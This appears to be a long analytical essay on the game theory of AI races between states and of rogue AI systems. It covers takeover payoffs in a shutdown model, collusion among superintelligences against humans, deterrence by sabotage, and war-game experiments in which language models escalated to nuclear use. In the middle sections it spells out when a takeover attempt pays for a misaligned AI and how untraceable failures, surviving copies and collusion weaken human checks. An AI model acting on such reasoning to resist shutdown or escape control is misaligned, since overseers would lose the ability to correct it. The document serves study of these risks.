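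Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these doubts to revise the payoffs of the AI race. They initially give a state 4 for racing while its rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Because a decisive advantage is less likely than it seems, they lower the 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing now ties with holding back if the rival holds back, and is still better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. To change that, holding back would have to be strictly better than racing when the rival also holds back. They argue separately that racing makes a rival more likely to race, which these payoffs leave out.

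They also argue that very rapid progress makes a developer more likely to lose control of its AI, and that a state that has lost control has no advantage to use. This risk is a good reason for a state not to count on winning, but it doesn't protect the balance of power, because an AI that is out of control may have the advantage instead.

Such an AI would still have to turn its ability into physical strength. Forethought works through a similar problem for a company with a monopoly on advanced AI. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. Suppose the company somehow acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its machines copy themselves, doubling in number every month, it ends up with $512 trillion, more than everyone else. If they take a year to double, which was Forethought's original estimate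 for the period just after human-level AI, it ends up with about $1.7 trillion. Forethought later judged faster doubling more plausible for a company whose AI had already improved itself greatly. A rogue system would have no lawful way to buy the first trillion dollars' worth, and it would have to hide or defend its factories while they multiplied.

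## One defector among many AI systems

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, both AI systems seek power from the start. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov suggests that peace may not hold even in a more hopeful scenario, where there are dozens or hundreds of capable systems and nearly all of them prefer peace.

### The conjecture

Saklakov's Conjecture 2 concerns a world with several advanced AI systems, each with its own confrontation incentive, Δ (its net gain from seizing control). Saklakov conjectures that if even one system has a Δ of zero or more, every equilibrium involves some conflict. Even a negative Δ for every system would probably not be enough for peace, since two aligned AIs with slightly different goals might still fight over resources.

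Saklakov offers no proof and leaves the game with many AIs to future work. The paper also states the conjecture in two ways. The first, that a single such AI could destabilise the whole system, is hard to dispute. The second is the much stronger claim that conflict is the only equilibrium.

Intuitively, one AI's bid for power could start a cascade. It forces other AIs and people to react, their reactions alarm still others, and conflict spreads even though most of the parties wanted peace. Suppose there are five AIs. The first attacks unprovoked, the second fights once it sees one other fighting, the third once it sees two, the fourth three, and the fifth four. All five end up at war. If the second AI instead waits until it sees two others fighting, the first attacks and nobody joins in. In both cases only one AI had a motive to start a fight, so the size of the war depended on how easily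 the others were alarmed.

Restraint can also break down when no one is afraid. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats whose captains hear on the radio that there are whales ahead. Ninety boats turn back, and the other ten go on and bring home a catch. The ninety have lost a day's income, and fewer of them may turn back next time. AI agents that ignore the rules could outcompete well-behaved ones in the same way. Bariach and Law expect any digital environment to include some agents that have gone rogue or that someone deliberately built without safeguards. They therefore want environments that can withstand a few bad actors, whereas Saklakov's condition for peace allows none.

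### The chance that at least one defects

If each of 100 systems independently has a 1 per cent chance of being motivated to seize power, the chance that none is motivated to do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one is motivated is about 63 per cent.

| Chance per system | 10 systems | 100 systems | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
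| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Running ten times as many systems cancels out a tenfold improvement in each one's reliability.

The AI researcher David Krueger complains in his newsletter, *The Real AI*, that many people seem to think an AI that lies, cheats or steals 1 per cent of the time is fairly good. He thinks that unless developers change course, an individual copy of a superintelligent system will almost certainly go rogue, whether because its user tells it to, it misreads a command, or it "snaps". Other writers worry more that every copy of a system will turn on people at once, after plotting in secret.

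If the 100 systems were copies with the same goals, there would be only a 1 per cent chance that any of them had the motive to defect, but then all 100 would have it. The average number of would-be defectors is one whether the systems are copies or independent. Similarity makes a defector less likely to appear, but if one does, there may be no system left to stop it.

### Why a rogue system is harder to deter than a state

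A nuclear power knows where an enemy government's cities are and can deter an attack by threatening them. A rogue AI system has no population or territory to threaten, and it may have copies elsewhere, so destroying one need not end its plans. People would also hurt themselves by destroying the power stations and computers it runs on. Its victims may not be able to tell whether the attacker was a rogue system, a hostile state or an AI acting on somebody's orders. The rogue system can also offer several rivals help against one another, and a government that fears its neighbour may prefer to use the system rather than help shut it down.

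Extending the shutdown model gives some idea of how much it matters whether people can trace a failed takeover to the right system. In the model's first example, staying under control was worth 50.25 and a successful takeover 99, so the AI needed a 51 per cent chance of success because failure left it with nothing. If people trace a failed attempt to the right system only half the time, and the AI otherwise carries on as before, it needs only a 34 per cent chance. If they trace one failure in ten, 9 per cent is enough. A surviving copy has the same effect as escaping detection, provided the AI cares only that some version of it carries on.

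### What other systems can do about it

The first objection to the conjecture is that Saklakov assumes a takeover has a fixed cost and always succeeds. If other capable systems would resist, an AI's chance of success, and therefore its Δ, depends on those systems.

Suppose four defenders each have an independent 20 per cent chance of stopping an attack. The attacker's chance of getting past all four is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. It needs a 51 per cent chance for an attack to be worthwhile, so it should hold back, even though its goals have not changed. With only three defenders, its chance would be 51.2 per cent, and attacking would be barely worthwhile.

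The conjecture could therefore be true and still be less alarming than it sounds. Peace may require every AI to have a negative Δ, but the others can make an AI's Δ negative by being ready to resist it. The number of defenders needed depends on the attacker. Deterring the more patient AI, which needed only a 9 per cent chance of success, would take 11. One would be enough to deter the AI that faced a smaller risk of shutdown and needed a 92 per cent chance.

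Defenders also have an easier task than the attacker, because countering a bid for dominance usually takes less time than achieving dominance (Wu 2022, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*). Seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. Wu adds that an AI with no concern for people might still protect them from a rival if it thought the rival would gain more from human extinction than it would itself. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, likewise expects AI agents to form coalitions against any agent that threatens to dominate the rest. All of this depends on the defenders being ready before the attack is over, and in the Lag-Attack-Defense model they may not be.

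The defenders must also be willing to devote resources to defence. Suppose a defender loses 5 units by staying ready and 100 if a takeover succeeds. If there are exactly four defenders, the minimum needed for deterrence, one that dropped out would save 5 but invite an attack with a 51 per cent chance of success, for an expected loss of 51, so it should stay. If there are ten, they could drop out one by one until only four remain, and the rest would still deter the attacker. Self-interest might therefore maintain deterrence, but with no margin for error about the attacker's strength.

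### Independence

The 41 per cent figure depends on the defenders failing independently. If they all have the same weakness, an attacker that gets past one gets past all four. Its chance of success is then 80 per cent, and the defenders no longer deter it.

Reality probably lies in between. Suppose the defenders have some chance of sharing a weakness and otherwise fail independently. Attacking is then worthwhile if that chance is above 25 per cent with four defenders, or above 58 per cent with ten. Adding more defenders raises this threshold only to about 63 per cent, because extra defenders don't help when a single weakness defeats them all.

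Some defectors, such as a system that has misread a command, will not weigh their chances of success. Deterrence is useless against them, but defence may still work. In the next table, each system is assumed to have a 1 per cent chance of attacking whatever the odds, and each of the others a 20 per cent chance of stopping the attack.

| Number of systems | At least one attacks | Takeover succeeds, independent defences | Takeover succeeds, shared weakness |
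|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 5% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.4% | 8% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | almost 0 | 51% |

If the systems' defences are independent, the risk is highest with four or five systems, because there are several possible attackers but too few defenders to stop them reliably. Adding more systems beyond that lowers the risk. If the systems share a weakness, however, every new one increases it.

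The last column describes a world in which the systems have different motives but the same defences. This is quite plausible, because one user's instructions could turn a single copy of a model against people while all the copies still share the flaws of their common design.

AI systems from different companies may well be quite similar. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued that new defensive technologies could protect people from the kind of AI takeover described in the forecast *AI 2027*. In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, one reader doubts that this would work without many independent AI systems. The reader argues that even if there were hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies instead of three to five, they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. If people relied on AIs to build the defences, those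 AIs could also deliberately build poor ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast, accepts that such technologies might work if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones.

*ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* points out that the copies of ChatGPT that answer different users are identical, and suggests that well-coordinated copies are more naturally thought of as one large agent than as a society. A hundred such copies may therefore provide only one defender against a rogue system.

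### Would superintelligences check one another or collude?

An AI that could stop an attack will do so only if it wants to. In the shutdown model, a misaligned AI would be better off without the threat of shutdown. If a rival's takeover would remove that threat, its payoff would be 99 instead of 50.25. It should then let the takeover happen if it thinks there is more than a 51 per cent chance that the victor would leave it alone. People can depend only on an AI that cares about them or fears the victor more than shutdown.

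The engineer Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years over what such systems would do. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed getting trustworthy answers from many AI systems that nobody trusts individually. Some would suggest plans and others would compete to find faults in them, so a single critic could expose a deceptive answer. According to Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990. Drexler thinks designers can choose the conditions that determine whether the systems collude.

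| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plot that can succeed without everyone | A plot that fails unless everyone joins |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Limited channels of communication |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions that others can't easily observe |
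| Shared knowledge of the situation | No shared knowledge of the situation |

Drexler thinks that developers will often want the conditions on the right anyway, because a varied group of critics also catches ordinary mistakes. Under those conditions, a single defector can help people instead of endangering them. If a plot needs 100 systems to stay silent and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. As with the defenders, that chance falls to 1 per cent if the systems all think alike.

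Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) instead predicts that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave people out, because they could reason reliably about one another's code and people could not. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants staples designing a complicated technology, and an AI that wants paperclips checking the design on people's behalf. The designer commits itself to giving the checker half the universe if the checker approves the design. Suppose the checker values half the universe at 50 and people offer it 1 for an honest report. It should accept the designer's offer if it sees more than a 2 per cent chance of getting its half. People could not match that offer, so they would have to make betrayal very unlikely to succeed.

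In a later online exchange, Drexler objected that dismissing a promising approach to safety requires something like a theorem, not just general remarks about clever agents. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody would produce a formal proof. He said that some possible set of twenty superintelligences surely includes one that would betray the others, but that what matters is which systems people can actually build with current methods. He could believe that fairly weak AIs would fail to cooperate, but he asked how people would use them to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that people could use them to design, test and build defences on a large scale before any stronger system appeared, and to limit the resources such a system could obtain.

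Other participants disputed whether AIs with different goals would have reason to stay loyal to one another. One argued that two AIs that each want to remake the universe are in a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so any alliance between them would be temporary. Another replied that the contest isn't zero-sum if people might switch both of them off. If an AI gets 1 for controlling the universe and 0 otherwise, two AIs that work together against people and then toss a coin for control can each expect 0.5, which is better than the 0 that both get from being switched off. Only an AI that hated its partner's victory as much as it valued its own would be indifferent between the coin toss and being switched off, because a coin toss between 1 and −1 is worth 0 on average.

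The first participant made a better point, that while people still have power, they are a third player that either AI could side with against the other. This resembles the balance-of-power example in which any two of three states can defeat the third, and here two of the three possible alliances include people.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that the alliance without people is still the most likely. In its analogy, a clever member of a tribe tries to play two colonising nations off against each other. The colonisers hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, but they talk to each other more often than to the tribe and understand each other better. By the time one of them has considered the tribe's offer, the other has found out about it and made a better one. Superintelligences could likewise hold many rounds of negotiation for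 each round that people managed to join.

A reply to that essay argues that AIs partly aligned with people would form a coalition around what they had in common, much as the democracies did in the Second World War. AIs with nothing in common would find it harder to stay allied. Partly aligned systems would probably also have different faults. If two AIs both wanted to preserve people, but one wanted to abolish pleasure and the other to increase it, they could compromise by preserving people and leaving their pleasures alone. This is the most hopeful version of the argument, but it requires some of the AIs to be partly aligned and their faults to be independent.

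In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city of sociopaths that a few children govern by setting the factions against one another. The children have a chest of treasure and reward anyone who reports a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Misaligned AIs helping people build an aligned superintelligence would be most tempted to seize power when the work was nearly finished, because they would never have another chance.

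Colluding AIs would still have to divide their gains, and could face the commitment problem that undermines other bargains. Another supplement, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, suggests that they might build one successor to pursue a combination of their goals. The essay about the colonisers acknowledges that each AI would be tempted to sabotage the successor in its own favour, but predicts that superintelligences would handle this problem at least as well as people who negotiate treaties.

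Weaker parties sometimes get good terms. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) observes that cats have trained people to feed them, stroke them and often pay for their medical care. It also notes that the checks in the American constitution work only because politicians have a limited ability to collude, a limit that superintelligences might not have.

Drexler and Yudkowsky partly address different questions. Drexler claims that people can arrange some AI systems so that they don't collude, while Yudkowsky predicts what superintelligences would do if they could reason about one another freely. Drexler's case seems stronger than Yudkowsky's for systems that answer questions, since their developers decide what each one knows and which others it can communicate with. It is much weaker for AIs that defend the world against a rogue system, because they would have to act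 publicly and repeatedly against an opponent that could make them offers.

### After the servers go off

Krueger describes a tabletop exercise in Washington that drew on *AI 2027*. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current and former officials. An AI system went rogue so conspicuously that the players agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers. But it took them a few months to secure everything, and by then a very capable AI was at large on a small number of computers. The game ended in defeat for the players, most of whom thought this AI would probably find a way to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

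One game can't show how likely this is, because the result depended on the players' own judgement of what a superintelligence could do. The more useful lesson is that when the players unplugged everything, they also switched off every AI that might have been able to compete with the rogue one.

Keeping AI systems running to defend against a rogue superintelligence would have its own dangers. Krueger suspects AIs that only carry out simple, predictable orders might lose to one, so people might have to hand the whole defence to systems that act faster than anyone can follow. They might also feel obliged to keep building stronger systems indefinitely, in case a rogue one is hiding.

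The alignment researcher Paul Christiano offers a reason for optimism, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. If aligned AIs are as capable as a rogue one, they can compete for control just as effectively, and the side with more resources should usually win. Krueger objects that this seems to require a perfectly aligned AI that never has to worry about its own creations going rogue. Without such an AI, any of the systems defending against a rogue could go rogue too.

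Whether the players were right to unplug the servers depends on whether the other systems had the same fault as the rogue. Suppose the rogue has a 60 per cent chance of winning if all the other systems are off. With them on, its chance is 20 per cent if they are sound and 100 per cent if they share its fault. People should then leave them on only if they think the chance of a shared fault is below 50 per cent. If the fault came from one user's instructions, leaving them on might be a reasonable bet. If it came from the way developers train all such systems, unplugging the servers might have been the players' best move, even though they lost.

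## What a rogue system does to rivalry between states

In the exercise Krueger describes, governments agreed to switch everything off only after an AI system had escaped. Before any escape, each government has to decide whether to build a superintelligence, hold back, or try to stop a rival from building one. If the finished system might obey nobody, winning the race is worth less, but a rival's project is also more frightening. This danger gives a state a reason to hold back only if doing so makes an escape less likely, which it may not if a rival will build the system anyway.

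### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without ruinous retaliation. A state has little reason to make a bid for dominance if it expects its rivals to thwart it by corrupting its AI's training in secret or damaging its data centres.

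A possible loss of control strengthens the threat of sabotage, because a rival's superintelligence endangers other states whether or not the rival controls it. Suppose a state puts the harm from a rival's dominance at 50 and the harm from an escaped superintelligence at 100. Sabotage would stop the project but might start a war, with a harm of 100 as well. If the rival were certain to keep control, sabotage would be worthwhile as long as the chance of war was below 50 per cent. If the AI had a 30 per cent chance of escaping, the expected harm from leaving the project alone would rise to 65, and so the threshold would rise to 65 per cent.

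That calculation assumes the state knows what the project will produce, but from outside, a project that will lead to a superintelligence may look the same as one that won't. If the state sees only a one-in-ten chance that the project will lead to a superintelligence, it should accept no more than a 6.5 per cent chance of war.

This is one of the main objections to MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, criticises the idea, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* takes the criticism further. No clear line separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance, and spies would seldom know enough about a rival's progress to justify a war. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that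 finished its superintelligence quickly enough might also be able to block an attack.

Mazarr expects a hair-trigger standoff in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid attention. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first. Mazarr seems right about the danger of mistakes. The claim that nobody will need such threats is less secure, because it depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single decisive step.

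### When no government is in charge

A threat can deter only someone who is able to comply with it. Before a superintelligence exists, a government can respond to the threat of sabotage by slowing down its AI development. Once the system has escaped, that government may want to shut it down as much as anyone else does but be unable to. Attacking the country would punish people who no longer control the outcome, and it would not deter the AI.

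Hendrycks and colleagues accept a similar limit with terrorists. MAIM needs rational actors, and threats affect only an opponent's intentions, so they propose keeping dangerous capabilities out of rogue groups' reach. A rogue superintelligence already has those capabilities, so it is too late to withhold them. States could still destroy the computers it runs on, but this would be defence rather than deterrence.

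The threat of sabotage might make an escaped system harder to contain, because it gives a government a reason to hide the escape. Suppose a government thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of recapturing the system alone and a 95 per cent chance with its rivals' help. Failure would do it 100 units of harm. If it asks for help, the rivals may attack instead, which would do it 80 units of harm. The expected harm is 30 units if the government stays silent, and 5 if it asks for help and the rivals do not attack. The government should therefore report the escape only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below one in three.

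States could agree not to attack any state that reports losing control of its AI, but a state that still had control might then make a false report to protect its project. Agreeing in advance on what counts as evidence of an escape would help prevent this. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact would combine shared warning signs with enforceable brakes and would not require trust.

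States can also prepare to withstand attacks, which is useful whether or not anyone directs the attacker. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to invest in computer security, disaster recovery and backup systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr also proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening data centres, which would protect them from a rival's strike but would also protect any rogue system running on them.

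### From mutual sabotage to shared risk

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the thinking that people do. The first game is a single prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two states cooperated, but sabotage is the dominant strategy, so each sabotages the other.

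Root then adds repeated play, the chance to strike first, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state that sabotages a peaceful rival gets 4 instead of 3, and the threat of retaliation can keep the peace if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If a wonder weapon raises the payoff from sabotage to 8, the discount factor must be at least 0.83. If a first strike could permanently disable the victim, the attacker would have no retaliation to fear.

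Repetition makes things worse, which is more surprising because it usually helps cooperation. One possible reason is that advantages accumulate, so a state that sabotages its rival this year starts the next year ahead.

Root's last version includes the growing risk of misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems, so the two states may have reason to cooperate to prevent that spread. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each state 10, and that any sabotage keeps a dangerous race going. Sabotaging a peaceful rival gains a state 1, so it stops being worthwhile once the race carries more than a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the total passes that level in the sixth year. But if the rival is already using sabotage, a state still gains 1 by doing the same, because the race will continue either way. The shared risk has turned the prisoner's dilemma into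 a stag hunt, in which both states may still choose the worse equilibrium of mutual sabotage.

An earlier RAND model gives an exact condition for this change. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), two states each choose a careful or a hurried pace. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one hurries, the careful state still has a chance x of finishing first. If either hurries, both pay a shared cost c, which covers loss of control as well as misuse and war. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

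(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt if c is larger than the left-hand side.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Hurrying then improves a state's expected share of the prize by 0.3 × 80 = 24. If c is above 24, a state does better to be careful when its rival is careful. If the rival hurries, hurrying is still better by 24, however large c is, because the rival has already imposed c on both. A state should therefore be careful only if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above 24/c. This threshold falls from 50 per cent when c is 48 to 10 per cent when c is 240, so a state needs less trust when the shared danger is greater, but it still needs some.

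Agreements on restraint may be easiest to keep while AGI still seems far away, because its arrival ends the game and with it the chance to punish a defector. Abraham and colleagues also study states that choose one pace and keep to it, while earning yearly benefits from ordinary AI. Suppose c is only 4, so that hurrying is worth 20 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, mutual care is stable as long as it earns each state about 1 more per year than hurrying alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn 20 more.

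### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state may prefer to pause even when its rival races. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the winner takes all. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. The chance that a winner keeps control is 1 if it paused and 0.85 if it raced. Writing s for this chance for the state itself and t for its rival, the state's expected payoff is

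chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C].

Who wins also depends on the gap in capability between the states and on uncertainty about what it takes to build a superintelligence. The greater this uncertainty, the less a state improves its odds by racing.

In a winner-takes-all race between equal rivals with little uncertainty, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. Its expected value is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), compared with 0.5 for each state if both pause. Racing alone is therefore worse than pausing when C is above about 1.6, which makes a mutual pause stable. The table applies the model's formulas to this case and to three others that each change one assumption.

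| Case | Mutual pause is stable if C is above | Both states pause whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice as much uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| One state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A large lead makes a mutual pause harder to sustain, because the state that is behind gains more by racing. In the last case, if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This may make an agreement harder to reach in practice. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept limits that keep it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal.

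In this model, pausing can be the best response to a racing rival because the state that pauses might still win, and would win safely. If the rivals are equal, it wins 18 per cent of the time, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, a rival that hurries imposes the full shared harm whatever the other state does.

Oddly, though, a state in the model can win the race while observing a moratorium. This makes the pause closer to a slow, perfectly safe race than to a ban. Under a real ban, nobody would win, and each state would keep whatever the present situation is worth to it. If that value were 0.3 instead of 0.5, C would have to be above 3.2, twice the original threshold, before equal rivals could rely on a mutual pause.

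Each government's choice depends on what it believes C to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this estimate is rising, and cite warnings by researchers, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. More recently, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between the two leaders. These are signs of concern, but they don't show whether a government thinks losing control would be one and a half times as bad as winning would be good, or ten times as bad.

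### Would states race anyway?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can have reason to hold back even if it does not fear extinction more than defeat. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. American leaders consider domination by China as bad as human extinction. Building therefore carries the lower risk of disaster, so the United States builds. If an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent, the United States would do better to hold back.

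The same leaders might race in Roussel and colleagues' model. If defeat is as bad as catastrophe and the winner takes all, C is zero. A state then races even against an equal rival that pauses, because that rival might still win. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, assume that a rival that holds back builds nothing.

They also argue that a superintelligence gives its builder a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grow too quickly for rivals to keep up. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they think such rapid progress makes a loss of control more likely, and they add that competition would take resources from work on control. In the example, if the chance of losing control were 25 per cent instead of 10, the United States should hold back even without an agreement.

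Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify a ban well enough, because the largest data centres are hard to hide and a superintelligence project would look different from most civilian work on AI. Inspections would therefore reveal few military secrets. They concede that verification would be harder if developers could spread the training over many sites or do it with much less computing power. Inspectors who can find a large data centre may still fail to find an escaped system running on a few computers.

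Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about a race that is already under way. A catastrophe would harm the winner and the loser alike, so that harm cancels out when a state compares finishing first with finishing second. States may therefore end up in what Tan calls a "suicide region", where they deploy their systems even though they expect to end up worse off.

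Suppose the first state to deploy has a 50 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and otherwise loses control, a catastrophe worth −1,000 to each state. Deploying first has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −500. The state therefore deploys, and would do so however bad the catastrophe was, because the risk is the same whichever state deploys first. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same argument without the mathematics, saying that states will see certain defeat as worse than a shared risk of extinction.

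The argument works only if the rival is almost certain to deploy. In the example, waiting is better if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the rival will also hold back, because the state might then avoid the danger altogether. The cancellation also requires both projects to be equally dangerous. If the rival were more careful and had only a 40 per cent chance of losing control, letting it go first would be worth −400, which is better than −450.

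Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues reach a different result because they assume that states choose before the race begins. But a race already under way can still end, and Tan's conclusion depends on each side believing that the other will not stop. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Even if they are right, Tan could also be right about two states that no longer expect restraint from each other.

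Tan does not expect small disasters to stop the race, because they do not reduce the prize. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and having the winner share the prize. In the example, if the winner gave half the prize to the loser, each side's expected payoff would be −475 whoever went first, so neither would gain by rushing. These measures would be hard to enforce, because a state that controlled a superintelligence could refuse to share or to pay damages, and a state that had lost control of one might have nothing left to share.

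### An agreement to punish defectors

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) suggests that a future superintelligence could itself enforce a treaty on AI. States and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks the treaty should lose more than they gained by breaking it. The agreement would appear so widely in public writing that developers could hardly keep it out of an AI's training data. A superintelligence that shared human ideas of fairness could refuse to reward the defectors who built it, or could punish them. Anyone planning to defect would have to take that risk into account.

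Suppose a defector expects to gain 100 from an AI that obeys it, to lose 100 if the AI goes rogue, and to get 0 from holding back. The defector puts the chance of an obedient AI at 60 per cent, a fair-minded AI at 20 per cent and a rogue one at 20 per cent. Without the agreement, a fair-minded AI would also bring it 100, so defecting would be worth 60 + 20 − 20 = 60. If the fair-minded AI would instead impose a penalty of 100, defecting would be worth 60 − 20 − 20 = 20, which is still better than holding back. Only a penalty above 200 would deter this defector, so Manheim has good reason to ask for a punishment larger than the gain. If obedient and fair-minded AIs were equally likely, at 40 per cent each, a penalty of 100 would be enough.

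The defector has some influence over these chances because it trains the AI. A state confident that it could build an obedient system would have little to fear from the agreement and the strongest reason to defect. Manheim replies that an AI with no regard for promises would be too untrustworthy for its own makers to want. Some governments would surely disagree, and would trust an AI that followed orders more than one that judged them.

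Under the proposal, states would also have to rely on an AI that would punish its makers against their will. They have good reason to prevent such an AI, because it would be outside any government's control, however good its motives. The threat of punishment also becomes less credible as developers get better at controlling AI systems.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change their incentives when survival is at stake. Manheim's proposal partly avoids this problem, because a superintelligence could impose penalties that no state could. But by the time it existed, the defection would already have happened, and punishment would not undo it. To punish the defector anyway, the AI would have to care about the agreement for its own sake. A humane AI might also be unwilling to make a whole population suffer for its government's decision. The agreement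 would give a rogue system with other goals no reason to act.

Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives slightly, and it would take little to make. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a slight shift can matter. If a state that hurried alone expected a penalty of 6, and the shared cost was 48, each state would need to be 44 per cent sure that its rival would be careful, instead of 50 per cent, before being careful itself. With a shared cost of 20, the same penalty would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, although each state would then need to be 92 per cent sure of its rival's care.

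## What AI systems have done in competitive games

The theory of restraint describes agents that work out their payoffs and act on them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, can play many of the games in that theory, and researchers have tested them in war games, board games and repeated dilemmas. The results are evidence about the theory only if a model could have held back and had something to gain from it.

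### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options. Eight were ways of yielding, from a symbolic concession to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions, and the other 21 ranged from a diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and could lie about it.

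No model ever yielded. The mildest choice any model made was to return to starting positions, which accounted for 45 of about 650 choices. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for the full 40 turns, and neither side went further than warning that it was considering nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the simulation's random accidents twice turned a lesser step by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

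The table leaves out wins against copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used nuclear weapons in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% of its games |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% of its games |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% of its games |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used nuclear weapons in one game out of six and lost to every other model, because its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it used them in every game. Restraint also breaks down in a truel when the players know which round is the last. But Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may have caused some of the difference. In two of the four deadline scenarios, leaders were told in their briefing that defeat would destroy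 their state or its government.

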